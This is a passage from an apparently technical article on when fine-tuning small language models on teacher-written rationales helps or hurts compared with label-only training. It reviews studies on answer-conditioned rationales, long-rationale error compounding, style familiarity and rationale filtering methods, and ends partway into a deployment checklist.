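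In 77 of the 119 harmful flips, the paragraph model predicted dementia for someone who didn't develop it, because it treated high body weight, smoking or weak cognitive scores as sufficient evidence. In the other 42, it missed a future case because the record contained no explicit dementia code. A teacher model that has to explain a known outcome will pick plausible risk factors, which many people without dementia also have. The small model learned to write plausible medical paragraphs, which doesn't require distinguishing people who will develop dementia from those who won't.

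Poor rationales are an unlikely explanation. A clinical expert gave a sample of the rationales average ratings between 7.0 and 8.7, apparently out of ten, for logic, medical correctness, relevance and faithfulness to the record. The team also put five worked examples with rationales into the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned. ROC-AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.552 when the models answered directly and 0.563 when they reasoned without examples. This is weaker evidence that the rationales are useful, because the examples also contained health records with risk estimates, and the team didn't test the examples without the rationales.

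The most informative experiment changed only the order of the training text.

| Model | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then the same rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

With the label first, both models did at least as well as with no rationale. The label is a tiny share of the training text in either order, so the diluted loss that Shi and colleagues describe can't explain why label-first training did better than rationale-first. The gain could come from predicting the label without depending on a rationale the model wrote itself, or from matching the order GPT-5.4 followed, since it was given the label before it wrote the explanation. Separating the two would take a teacher that hadn't seen the labels, which the team didn't try.

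A repeat of the main comparison on cardiovascular disease, with one model and one seed, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.669 for label-only training and 0.632 for training with the rationale before the label. However, the label-only model flagged only 3% of the future cases, compared with 12% for the rationale model, so the better choice depends on whether a clinic needs a ranking or a yes-or-no decision.

In 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues had found the same advantage for putting the answer first, with much smaller models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about commonsense and school science. The accuracies below are averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

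| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then label | 69.9% |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 32.7% |
| Label, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |

Shuffling the words in a rationale lowers accuracy by about one point when the rationale comes after the label, but by much more when it comes first. On QuaRel, which has two options per question, all three models trained to write shuffled rationales before the label scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of their outputs probably contained no answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked most of the words in the rationales, the models wrote mask symbols until they reached the output limit, without giving an answer.

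The gain from a rationale placed after the label seems to come from the words that connect the question with the answer, such as "strength" and "throw" in a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster. Wadhwa and colleagues picked the 15 words of each rationale that most influenced a trained model's answer, and training on those words alone worked as well as training on the whole rationale. Training on 15 words that were merely similar to the answer gave no gain.

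Unlike the dementia models, these models also gained from coherent rationales placed before the label, in all nine combinations. Their label-only baselines were weak, which left more to gain. GPT-2, for example, got only 59% of the two-option questions right. The published example rationale also begins "The answer is B because", so a model that writes it gives its answer before any reasons. If many of the rationales began that way, putting the rationale before the label differed less from putting it after than it appears.

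### Rationales written with the answer in view

A teacher that knows the answer can write a convincing rationale without working anything out. In the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues isolated this effect by changing only the teacher's prompt. Qwen3-8B solved the same 935 problems twice, first without seeing the answer and then with a prompt that gave the answer and asked for reasoning leading to it. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the correct solutions from each set.

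On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% before this training. The copy trained on answer-blind solutions scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9%. With one seed, the answer-blind copy solved 86 problems that the answer-conditioned copy missed, and missed 8 that the answer-conditioned copy solved. The drop in accuracy from training on answer-conditioned solutions was zero on the easiest problems, about 20 points on the two hardest levels, and 27 points on AIME.

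Lee and colleagues traced most of the accuracy loss to solutions that state the answer early. They call a solution "answer-first" if it states the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. The answer-conditioned solutions were answer-first 47.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. The small model trained on answer-conditioned solutions learned to do the same, stating its final answer early in 48.7% of its test solutions, compared with 36.5% for the copy trained on answer-blind solutions. An early answer was always right in training because the teacher had been told it, but at test time it is a guess, and the model may use the rest of its reasoning only to justify it.

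To check whether the early statements were responsible, the team split the 935 answer-conditioned solutions into two groups and trained a new copy of the model on each.

| Solutions used for training | Number | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned version states the answer early | 438 | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| Answer-conditioned version doesn't | 497 | 86.2% | 94.8% |

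The early-answer solutions caused most of the drop in accuracy, but the others still lowered it by 8.6 points, so filtering out early answers only partly fixes the problem.

The trained model also had trouble finishing its solutions, and it gave no readable answer on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind copy. It had trained on shorter solutions, because a teacher that knows the answer explores less, but it wrote longer ones at test time. This suggests that it never learned to search for an unknown answer and then stop.

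The wording of the teacher's prompt mattered more than whether the teacher could see the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the small model scored 90.7%. Lee and colleagues describe this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, but by their figures the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, which is closer to three-quarters. Two more neutral prompts that also showed the answer lowered accuracy by only 1.3 and 0.7 points. The dementia study used the more harmful kind of instruction, telling GPT-5.4 to explain why the label was correct. It also forbade GPT-5.4 to write the label, which may have prevented early answers but not one-sided reasoning.

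Lee and colleagues tested an approach used in many pipelines, which show the teacher the answer only for problems it failed to solve. With Qwen3-8B, this made 46% of the training solutions answer-conditioned, and the small model scored 4.0 points lower than when trained on the answer-blind solutions alone. With a weaker model, the loss was 1.5 points. The extra problems added new content, but not enough to offset the harm from the answer-conditioned solutions.

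A team can estimate the risk before training by asking the teacher for a small sample of solutions, with and without showing it the answer, and comparing how often the solutions state the answer early. Across eight models that each trained on their own solutions, the difference in early-answer rates had a 0.96 correlation with the later accuracy penalty. The largest differences, about 26 points, came with penalties of 29 and 30 points, while a model with no difference lost 1.2 points. Eight models is a small sample, and it excludes a ninth model because both of its trained copies collapsed.

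The experiment has three limits that matter for small-model fine-tuning. First, the effect is uncertain when a small model learns from a bigger one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions lost 6.9 points on average, but results varied across the three seeds, with losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2. Second, the comparison doesn't include a label-only model. Third, Qwen3-8B had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started at 79.6%, rose to 89.7% with answer-blind solutions and 82.4% with answer-conditioned ones, so putting the answer in the prompt reduced that model's gain but didn't cause a loss.

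The third limit concerns classification. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and GPQA, and conclude that the harm is confined to tasks that require a derivation. But the models they tested there had trained on the mathematics solutions. The result shows that bad habits from mathematics didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show what happens when a model trains on answer-conditioned rationales for the multiple-choice questions themselves.

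A small model can also copy sentences that make sense only because the teacher was given the answer. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, had an 8-billion-parameter teacher explain 18,388 case reports with the diagnosis in its prompt, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the explanations. The teacher often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The small model copied this wording and claimed to know the ground truth in 33.9% of its outputs on 2,000 test cases. In 89.1% of those outputs, it named the wrong disease.

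Singh and colleagues then deleted these phrases from the training text with a simple pattern search and trained again. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| What the unfiltered model wrote | Cases | Right, unfiltered model | Right, filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "ground truth" phrase | 1,322 | 271 | 290 |
| The phrase with the correct disease | 74 | 57 | 37 |
| The phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 16 | 64 |
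| All | 2,000 | 344 | 391 |

Accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%. The filtered model got only 64 of the 604 cases right, so most of them were probably hard anyway. It also lost 20 correct answers among the 74 cases where the phrase had named the correct disease, though some of that loss is expected in any group chosen because the other model did well on it. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of the net gain of 47 cases may be seed noise.

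On its own, this teacher diagnosed only 15.5% of the test cases correctly, so keeping only the correct rationales it wrote without seeing the answer would have discarded most of the training data. Singh and colleagues didn't train a label-only model, but it might well have been a strong competitor. A keyword search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar case was right 39% of the time, twice as often as the best model they trained.

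### Long rationales give errors more chances

Suppose that a model gets each step of a rationale right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent and that a single mistake spoils the answer. The probability of a right answer after n steps is then

P(right) = pⁿ

If errors are independent, a small model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get all 20 steps of a rationale right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A teacher that is right 99.8% of the time per step would get through the same rationale without error 96% of the time. A rationale length that suits the teacher can therefore be too long for the small model. Breaking a problem into smaller steps can still help, but only if each step becomes easier. Ten steps at 96% each also give about 66%, so going from ten steps to twenty helps little unless it more than halves the error rate per step.

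The formula is too pessimistic for models that check their work, since they can notice and correct mistakes. The long rationales of recent reasoning models contain many such checks. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can learn to write such rationales. They fine-tuned nine models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and measured average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

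After 8,000 examples, accuracy had dropped in every family of models. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Most models recovered with more data. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 examples, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest models never recovered. After all 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14% before training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

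Luo and colleagues suggest that the models learn the style of long reasoning before the substance. Before training, fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' outputs contained reflection, such as a pause to reconsider. After training on 8,000 examples, about 75% did. In the models the researchers examined closely, outputs with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

To test whether length alone could lower accuracy, the team wrote 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no mathematical knowledge beyond calculation. After training on 8,000 rationales, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these expressions fell by 30%, while its outputs grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. In a published example, a smaller model restates the same equations several times and makes new mistakes.

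This fits the idea of compounding errors, but training could also have made each step less reliable, and the experiment can't separate the two. Qwen2.5-14B reached 66% after training on 32,000 examples while writing about 4,000 tokens per answer, so long outputs aren't harmful in themselves. The recovery may not have required more varied data, since larger training sets presumably also meant more weight updates. Luo and colleagues compare each model with itself before training, not with a model trained only on labels, so the accuracy losses they report show that training damaged an ability the model already had.

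*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared long rationales with short ones by training models of different sizes on 7,500 mathematics problems. Two 32-billion-parameter teachers wrote the solutions, one long and the other short. A separate comparison used two teachers that both wrote in the ordinary short style, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

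| Qwen2.5 model | Short rationales | Long rationales | Weaker teacher | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |

Short rationales worked better for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and long ones for models with 7 billion or more. Llama models showed the same pattern. A stronger teacher hurt only the smallest models, though the evidence for that is weaker. Kajitsuka and colleagues found no reliable sign of such an effect when they repeated some of their tasks with several seeds. The 7,500 training problems also fall in the range where Luo and colleagues saw the worst damage, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model might have done better with long rationales if it had trained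 on more of them.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues mixed one part long rationales with four parts short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9 with the mixture, 43.4 with short rationales alone, and 40.3 with long ones alone. But the average gives every benchmark the same weight, so three of the 40 problems on one benchmark account for more than half of the 2.5-point gain over short rationales.

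A team can also shorten the rationales it already has. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed teacher rationales by deleting parts of them or having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. Accuracy stayed at or above 90% of its original level over a wide range of compression, then dropped sharply. Long rationales tolerated more compression than short ones because they repeat their main steps in different words.

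The best way to compress rationales depended on the task. On mathematics, the more a rewrite changed the order and division of the steps, the more accuracy fell. On the general benchmarks, which were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, drastic rewriting did at least as well as careful trimming. Lyu and colleagues suggest that drastic rewriting removes noise on these questions, since many different rationales can support the same option, whereas each line of a calculation depends on the previous one. Deleting single words was risky for mathematics if the method removed numbers and operators. When the team protected those symbols, the difference between the deletion methods mostly disappeared.

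Shorter training text doesn't guarantee shorter outputs. Models trained on compressed versions of short rationales wrote correspondingly shorter ones, but models trained on compressed versions of long rationales remained wordy. A team that shortens its rationales to limit compounding errors should therefore measure the length of the small model's outputs. The study compares compressed rationales only with uncompressed ones, so it can't show whether either beats label-only training.

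Long rationales also lower accuracy when the model runs out of space before it answers. *D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B gave no readable answer to 30.9% of the GPQA science questions within about 8,200 tokens. Preference training, which taught the model to favour well-organised rationales over flawed ones, cut that share to 4.2% and raised accuracy from 43.0% to 52.8%. If every missing answer had earned the 25% expected from guessing, the scores would have been 50.8% and 53.9%, so most of the gain came from finishing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same rationales might not have had this effect, and Ubukata reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's general ability in early trials.

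### Familiar style can matter more than correctness

Length is one way a teacher's text can differ from what the small model would write. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied the difference more generally by training models on three sets of solutions. People wrote the first set, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the other two, one containing only solutions that reached the right answer and the other only solutions that reached a wrong one.

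On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on Gemma's correct solutions and 40% after training on its wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39%, 58% and 59%. On the harder MATH problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% with human solutions, 23% with correct ones and 19% with wrong ones.

Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to how familiar the text is to the model. They measured familiarity by the loss at the start of training, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. A lower loss means more familiar text. For the MATH solutions, the loss was 0.86 for human text and 0.57 for Gemma's correct solutions, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 42% and 57% per token.

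The other part of the explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can be mostly right. When the team read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions, six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning. A filter that checks only the final answer would have kept those four and discarded the six.

To test familiarity separately, the team had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% on MATH and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 30% to 37%, which was better than training on the correct solutions that Gemma had written itself. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the model than the originals, so they may have helped for another reason, such as a clearer layout.

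Correctness still matters when the style is the same. In the Countdown game, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones, both by the same teacher. After training on MATH solutions that Gemma had deliberately filled with errors, its accuracy fell to 8%, although the starting loss was as low as for good solutions. A training mix with a quarter of these flawed solutions worked about as well as human text. The published scores are the highest test accuracy reached during each run, which inflates the score for every condition and could favour the ones whose accuracy fluctuated most.

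Chandra and colleagues had no label-only condition, so their results can help a team choose between sources of rationales but can't show whether to use rationales at all. The results may explain why Li and colleagues found that the smallest models learned better from a smaller teacher, whose text is probably closer to their own. They also fit Lee and colleagues' finding, because a model that can't answer a question would rarely write the kind of reasoning that a teacher writes when it can.

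### From symptom to cause

If a model trained to write rationales is less accurate than the label-only model, its errors and outputs can help identify which cause to test first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model is right when it answers directly and wrong when it writes a rationale first | It follows its own faulty text | Retrain with the label placed before the same rationales |
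| Wrong rationales cite true facts that don't settle the question | The training rationales justify labels without separating the classes | Count how often the cited evidence occurs in each class |
| Outputs state an answer early and then defend it, or refer to a "ground truth" | The teacher saw the answer | Generate answer-blind rationales for the same items and retrain |
| Many outputs contain no readable answer | The rationales are too long for the output limit | Raise the limit, then retrain on shorter rationales for the same items |
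| Accuracy falls as problems need more steps, even in plain arithmetic | Errors compound | Compare accuracy on expressions of 5 to 15 operations before and after training |
| The untrained model has a high loss on the rationales | Their style is unfamiliar | Have a model from the same family paraphrase them, and retrain |
| Accuracy is low even with the label first | The rationale tokens dominate the loss | Give the label its own loss |

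## Using rationales only where they help

Even carefully made rationales will turn some right answers into wrong ones. A team can limit the damage by deciding, question by question, whether to use the rationale. In the invented example, a perfect selector would take the label-only model's answer on the 60 questions where only that model is right, and the rationale model's answer on the 90 where only the rationale model is right. Including the questions both models get right, it would answer 720 + 90 + 60 = 870 correctly, or 87.0%, which is the highest score possible when choosing between the two models' answers.

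### How good a filter has to be

A filter reads the question and the rationale and either lets the rationale through or blocks it. When it blocks one, the system gives the label-only answer. Suppose a filter blocks half of the harmful rationales and a fifth of the beneficial ones. The system then keeps 72 of the 90 corrections and suffers 30 of the 60 spoiled answers:

780 + 72 − 30 = 822

That is 82.2%, compared with 81.0% when every rationale gets through.

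Let x be the share of harmful rationales that the filter blocks and y the share of beneficial ones. Blocking saves 60x answers and costs 90y, so the filter raises accuracy only if

60x > 90y, or x > 1.5y

A filter that blocks 20% of the beneficial rationales therefore has to block more than 30% of the harmful ones. Blocking half of all rationales at random would lower accuracy to 79.5%.

If rationales do more harm than good overall, a filter has to beat the label-only model, which means letting through more beneficial rationales than harmful ones. In the dementia study by Su and colleagues, 45 flips were beneficial and 119 harmful, so a filter would have to pass beneficial rationales at more than 2.6 times the rate of harmful ones. A perfect selector would have raised accuracy there from 85.5% to 90.7%, so even a much weaker model can be worth consulting on some items.

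A filter can't reach the full ceiling because some flips come from seed noise, and the text of a rationale can't show which way those flips will go. In the invented example, two label-only runs differed by 35 flips each way, so a perfect selector between them would score 81.5% without any rationales. If 35 of the 60 harmful flips are noise, a filter can catch at most the other 25, which would bring accuracy to 83.5%.

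A filter tuned on the test flips will look better than it is. Suppose someone tries 100 useless rules, each blocking a random tenth of the rationales. On average, such a rule blocks about six harmful rationales and nine beneficial ones, a net loss of three correct answers. But by chance, the best of the 100 would seem to gain about six. A flexible enough filter could memorise all 150 flips and score 87.0%, yet be useless on new questions.

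Compared with the unfiltered system, the 82.2% filter improves the outcome on 30 questions and worsens it on 18. McNemar's test gives χ² = 12² / 48 = 3.0, or p ≈ 0.08. Even a fair test would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain.

### Falling back to a direct answer

*Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) presents SelF-Reasoner, a system of this kind built from small T5 models. One model writes a rationale, and a second accepts or rejects it. A third answers from the question and the rationale if the rationale was accepted, and from the question alone if it wasn't. The system needs no large model at test time. Its training rationales were human-written or followed a fixed pattern, so the results may differ with LLM-written ones.

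One question was where to put a picture frame that isn't hung vertically. The small model's rationale ruled out the table, which led to the answer "wall". The filter blocked that rationale, and the direct answer, "table", was correct.

| Task and size of the answering model | Label-only | Every rationale used | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science), 60 million parameters | 71.54% | 66.37% | 69.55% |
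| ScienceQA, 220 million | 83.09% | 79.32% | 83.45% |
| ScienceQA, 770 million | 86.53% | 84.98% | 87.24% |
| ECQA, 220 million | 58.07% | 54.95% | 58.48% |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of given words), 220 million | 64.22% | 76.80% | 80.06% |

The filter always beat using every rationale, but clearly beat label-only fine-tuning only on LastLetter. The ScienceQA gains over the label-only model are 15 and 30 questions out of 4,241, and the ECQA gain is five out of 1,221. Retraining with a new seed could produce differences of that size.

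Wu and colleagues also published the errors of the 220-million-parameter system on ScienceQA, which show that its filter did only slightly better than break-even. The system got 477 questions wrong both with and without a rationale, so even a perfect filter would reach only about 89% accuracy. If the combined answering model is as accurate with and without rationales as the separately trained models in the table, 240 rationales were beneficial and 400 harmful. The filter let through 86 of the beneficial ones (36%) and 71 of the harmful ones (18%), for a net gain of 15 answers. To improve accuracy, it had to pass beneficial rationales at more than 1.7 times the rate of harmful ones, and it passed them at about twice the rate.

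The filter's training target probably limited its benefit. It learned to recognise rationales that lead to a correct answer, and it was right about 77% to 81% of the time. But blocking a rationale changes accuracy only when exactly one of the two answers, with the rationale or without it, is correct. In the invented example, such a filter would train on 810 good rationales and 190 bad ones, while its decisions would affect accuracy only on the 150 flips. Training on the flips would match the goal better but leave far fewer examples.

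A filter also needs rationales for questions the rationale model hasn't trained on. The ScienceQA model got about 90% of its own training questions right, so it produced few bad rationales there. Wu and colleagues generated the bad ones with a weaker version that scored 60%. A team could instead train the rationale model on four-fifths of the data and collect its rationales on the remaining fifth, repeating until every question has been held out once. The filter would then train on the kind of mistake it has to catch in use.

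On LastLetter, the filter is a rule that every given word must appear in the rationale. The small model sometimes replaced a word, for example "fascinating" with "funny", which changes the last letter. The rule added 3.3 points with almost no extra compute. When a rationale has to copy something from the input, a check like this is worth trying before a trained filter.

### Learning how much to trust each rationale

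A model can give a rationale partial weight, whereas a filter either uses it or discards it. In fake-news detection, according to the survey *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), large language models often do worse than fine-tuned small models at classifying articles directly, but they write useful rationales about an article's style, facts and logic. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, therefore use the large model only as an adviser. Their small model reads the article with the large model's rationales and learns from the labels how much to rely on each one. When a rationale gets almost no weight, the prediction depends almost entirely on the article, much as it would after a filter's fallback.

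This network, called ARG, needs no separate filter, but it needs the large model for every article. Hu and colleagues also trained ARG-D, which learns to imitate ARG but reads only the article. On two real-world datasets, both networks beat small models, large models and combinations of the two. The small-model baselines allow a comparison with training without rationales, but overall scores don't show how often the large model's rationales turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

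In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) also removed the rationales before deployment. They gave Llama 3 the true label of each news item and had it write one rationale that supported the label and one that undermined it. Llama 3 also rated the item's credibility from 0 to 100. If a rationale didn't move the rating in the intended direction, Llama 3 rewrote it, up to a fixed number of attempts. They then trained BERT encoders to represent each news item as similar to its sound rationale and different from its misleading one.

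Testing that model with rationales would have leaked the labels, so Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a student model that takes only the news text as input. The student outperformed fine-tuned small models on three datasets. Deliberately wrong rationales can therefore be useful in training, at least when they are identified to the model as wrong.

### Making the model use good rationales

A small model can also ignore a rationale that would have helped. Wang and colleagues designed PINTO to prevent this. GPT-NeoX, a frozen language model with 20 billion parameters, writes a rationale for every answer option without knowing which is correct. T5-base then scores each option using the question and that option's rationale. If GPT-NeoX wrote only one rationale per question, it would in effect choose the answer itself.

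Half of the training objective is the usual loss. The other half uses damaged rationales, which the team either hid from the model or altered by replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones. For these, the training target is less certain:

target = (1 − ε) × correct answer + ε × equal share for every option

With five options and ε = 0.2, for example, the correct option's target falls from 1 to 0.84, and each wrong option gets 0.04. Answering confidently from the question alone no longer gives the lowest loss, so the penalty discourages the model from ignoring the rationale. The accuracies below are averages over four seeds, with standard deviations.

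| Dataset | Label-only | Rationales, ordinary training | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68% (0.19) | 59.48% (0.41) | 61.67% (0.31) |
| StrategyQA | 58.12% (2.53) | 57.11% (2.66) | 60.87% (2.66) |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 55.85% (0.90) | 56.65% (0.70) | 58.85% (1.37) |
| QASC | 35.58% (0.64) | 37.50% (0.55) | 37.82% (1.48) |

On StrategyQA, ordinary training with rationales scored one point lower than label-only training, which is well within seed noise and so weak evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues attribute such disappointing results to models not using the rationales properly. To test this, they gave the trained models rationales written for a different, randomly chosen question with the same answer options. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered accuracy by only 0.88 points after ordinary training, compared with 2.62 points after PINTO training. The ordinary model had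 evidently learned to answer mostly without the rationales.

PINTO beat label-only training on all four datasets, by 2.2 to 3.0 points, even though its teacher, GPT-NeoX, was less accurate than the label-only model on each. But the choice of teacher barely mattered on CommonsenseQA, where PINTO scored 61.10% with rationales from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 61.32% with rationales from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Better rationales should have helped more, so some of the gain may come from PINTO's softened targets, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting. Training a label-only model with softened targets would help test this.

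The penalty gives no protection against a convincing wrong rationale, so a team that uses it might still want a filter.

CoPeD, the method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, teaches the small model to recognise and repair bad reasoning. GPT-3.5 writes a correct and a wrong rationale for each question. In one training task, the small model reads the question and writes the correct rationale, the sentence "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the other, it reads the question with the wrong rationale and the sentence "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct rationale.

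CoPeD also gives less weight to training examples that seem unreliable. If L_r is the loss on the rationale and L_a the loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

The sum in the inner brackets equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example gets less weight if either its rationale or its answer is hard to predict. With τ = 5, an example whose larger loss is 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one whose larger loss is 3. Bad rationales and hard questions can both raise the loss, so the formula may also reduce the weight of the examples from which the model has most to learn.

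On held-out questions from BIG-Bench Hard, LLaMA-2-7B scored 58.5% after ordinary rationale training and 69.8% with CoPeD. The 69.8% is the best result from five values of τ on the same test set, and the worst was 64.8%, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. Every distillation baseline in the comparison trains on rationales, so the result doesn't show whether CoPeD beats label-only fine-tuning. The trained model also can't reliably tell whether its own rationales are right, so it can't be used to filter them.

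### Choosing which rationales to train on

A team can also select rationales before training. In their misinformation study, Wang and colleagues (a different team from PINTO's) measured the effect of removing one step of a rationale at a time. Their method, LonsRex, uses that measurement to score rationales for selection. Three Qwen models each wrote one rationale per claim for about 316,000 claims. The team discarded rationales with wrong verdicts or formatting faults, leaving 598,000. It then favoured rationales in which most steps raised the probability of the verdict, and those that used lines of checking that recurred across the three rationales and seemed to influence the verdict. The team used the best 200,000 as the training set.

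| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Examples | Average accuracy on four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LonsRex selection | 200,000 | 83.1% |
| One teacher's correct rationales (Qwen3-32B) | 202,000 | 78.8% |
| All correct rationales from the three teachers | 598,000 | 75.8% |
| Labels only | 316,000 | 58.3% |

The selected rationales beat a set three times as large, so checking only the final answer seems to let through many poor rationales. The comparison lacks a control trained on a random 200,000 of the 598,000, which would show how much of the gain comes from selecting by score and how much from using a smaller set.

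The 25-point lead over label-only training isn't very informative, because the label-only model did worse than always answering "real". It scored 40.5% on PolitiFact++, where always answering "real" would score 66.7%, and it trailed that strategy by about six points on average over the four test sets. The training claims came from a mixture of older collections, so the model may have learned features of those collections that didn't carry over to the newer test claims.

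Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, present MoRSD, which lets the small model itself choose. For each question, they collect several teacher rationales, filter the set until its share of correct answers reaches a threshold, and drop near-duplicates until six remain. They then compute a difficulty score for each rationale:

difficulty = perplexity of the answer given question and rationale / perplexity of the answer given question alone

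Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a one-token answer it is 1/P, so a rationale that raises the correct answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.90 has a difficulty of 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. This is the earlier graded score in another form, computed with the small model before it trains on the task. MoRSD keeps the three rationales with the lowest difficulty. A likely weakness is that a rationale that plainly states the answer makes the answer easy to predict, so MoRSD may favour rationales that leak the answer.

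MoRSD raised accuracy by an average of 4.6% over the baseline across its datasets while using fewer rationales. Without the difficulty selection, a 60-million-parameter model's accuracy fell on five of seven datasets and stayed the same on two. The largest drop, 7.2 points, is about 11 questions. The same model's score on an object-tracking task varies between 82.2% and 84.7% across results tables, so small differences are not very reliable. All of the trained baselines use rationales, so the results don't show how MoRSD compares with label-only fine-tuning.

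Selection doesn't save teacher calls, because the teacher must write every rationale before the small model can reject any. It can also leave too few examples. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose a simulated spacecraft hinge from sensor readings. They used 11 teachers, all of which saw the correct labels. An automatic filter checked each rationale's format, whether the numbers it quoted appeared in the readings, whether its labels were correct, and whether it mentioned that the teacher had seen them.

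The number of rationales that passed the filter predicted the small model's score (rank correlation 0.92). The share that passed hardly predicted it (0.17, p = 0.62), and neither did the teacher's own accuracy (−0.07, over nine teachers). Qwen3.5-27B's rationales passed 99% of the time, but it supplied only 122, and its student scored 0.589 on macro F1, an average of F1 over the classes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rationales passed 82% of the time, but it supplied 2,044, and its student scored 0.780.

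The 0.92 doesn't prove that more rationales make a better student. Sun and colleagues set a different generation budget for each teacher, so the effect of the number of rationales can't be separated from the effect of the teacher. The benefit also seems to flatten out, since a teacher with 778 rationales produced a student that scored 0.767. The two students whose teachers wrote the longest rationales, averaging more than 1,200 characters, often failed to produce readable output.

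The same small model scored 0.868 after training on 8,000 labels alone, nearly nine points above the best student trained with rationales. Each student trained on only 2,400 label-only examples plus its rationales, so some of the gap may come from the amount of data. But the labels already existed, so a team in that position would have paid extra for rationales and ended up with a worse classifier.

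| Method | When it acts | Comparison with label-only fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SelF-Reasoner | Prediction | Yes. Clear gain on LastLetter, tiny gains on four other comparisons' worth of data except the smallest model, which lost 2.0 points |
| ARG and ARG-D | Prediction; ARG-D needs no rationale | Yes, against small-model baselines. Better on two datasets |
| PINTO | Training, with rationales also needed at prediction | Yes. Gains of 2.2 to 3.0 points |
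| CoPeD | Training | No |
| LonsRex | Selection of training data | Yes, but the label-only model failed |
| MoRSD | Selection of training data | No |
| Spacecraft study | Selection of training data | Yes. The best student was nearly nine points worse |

### From pilot to deployment

1. **Train the label-only model first.** Tune it properly and train it with several seeds, because every later step needs it as a baseline and a fallback. If it already scores above roughly 84%, the difficulty rule from Zhu and colleagues predicts no gain from learning to write rationales.

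2. **Set aside two sets of labelled questions.** Use one to count flips and build any filter, and leave the other untouched until the final comparison.

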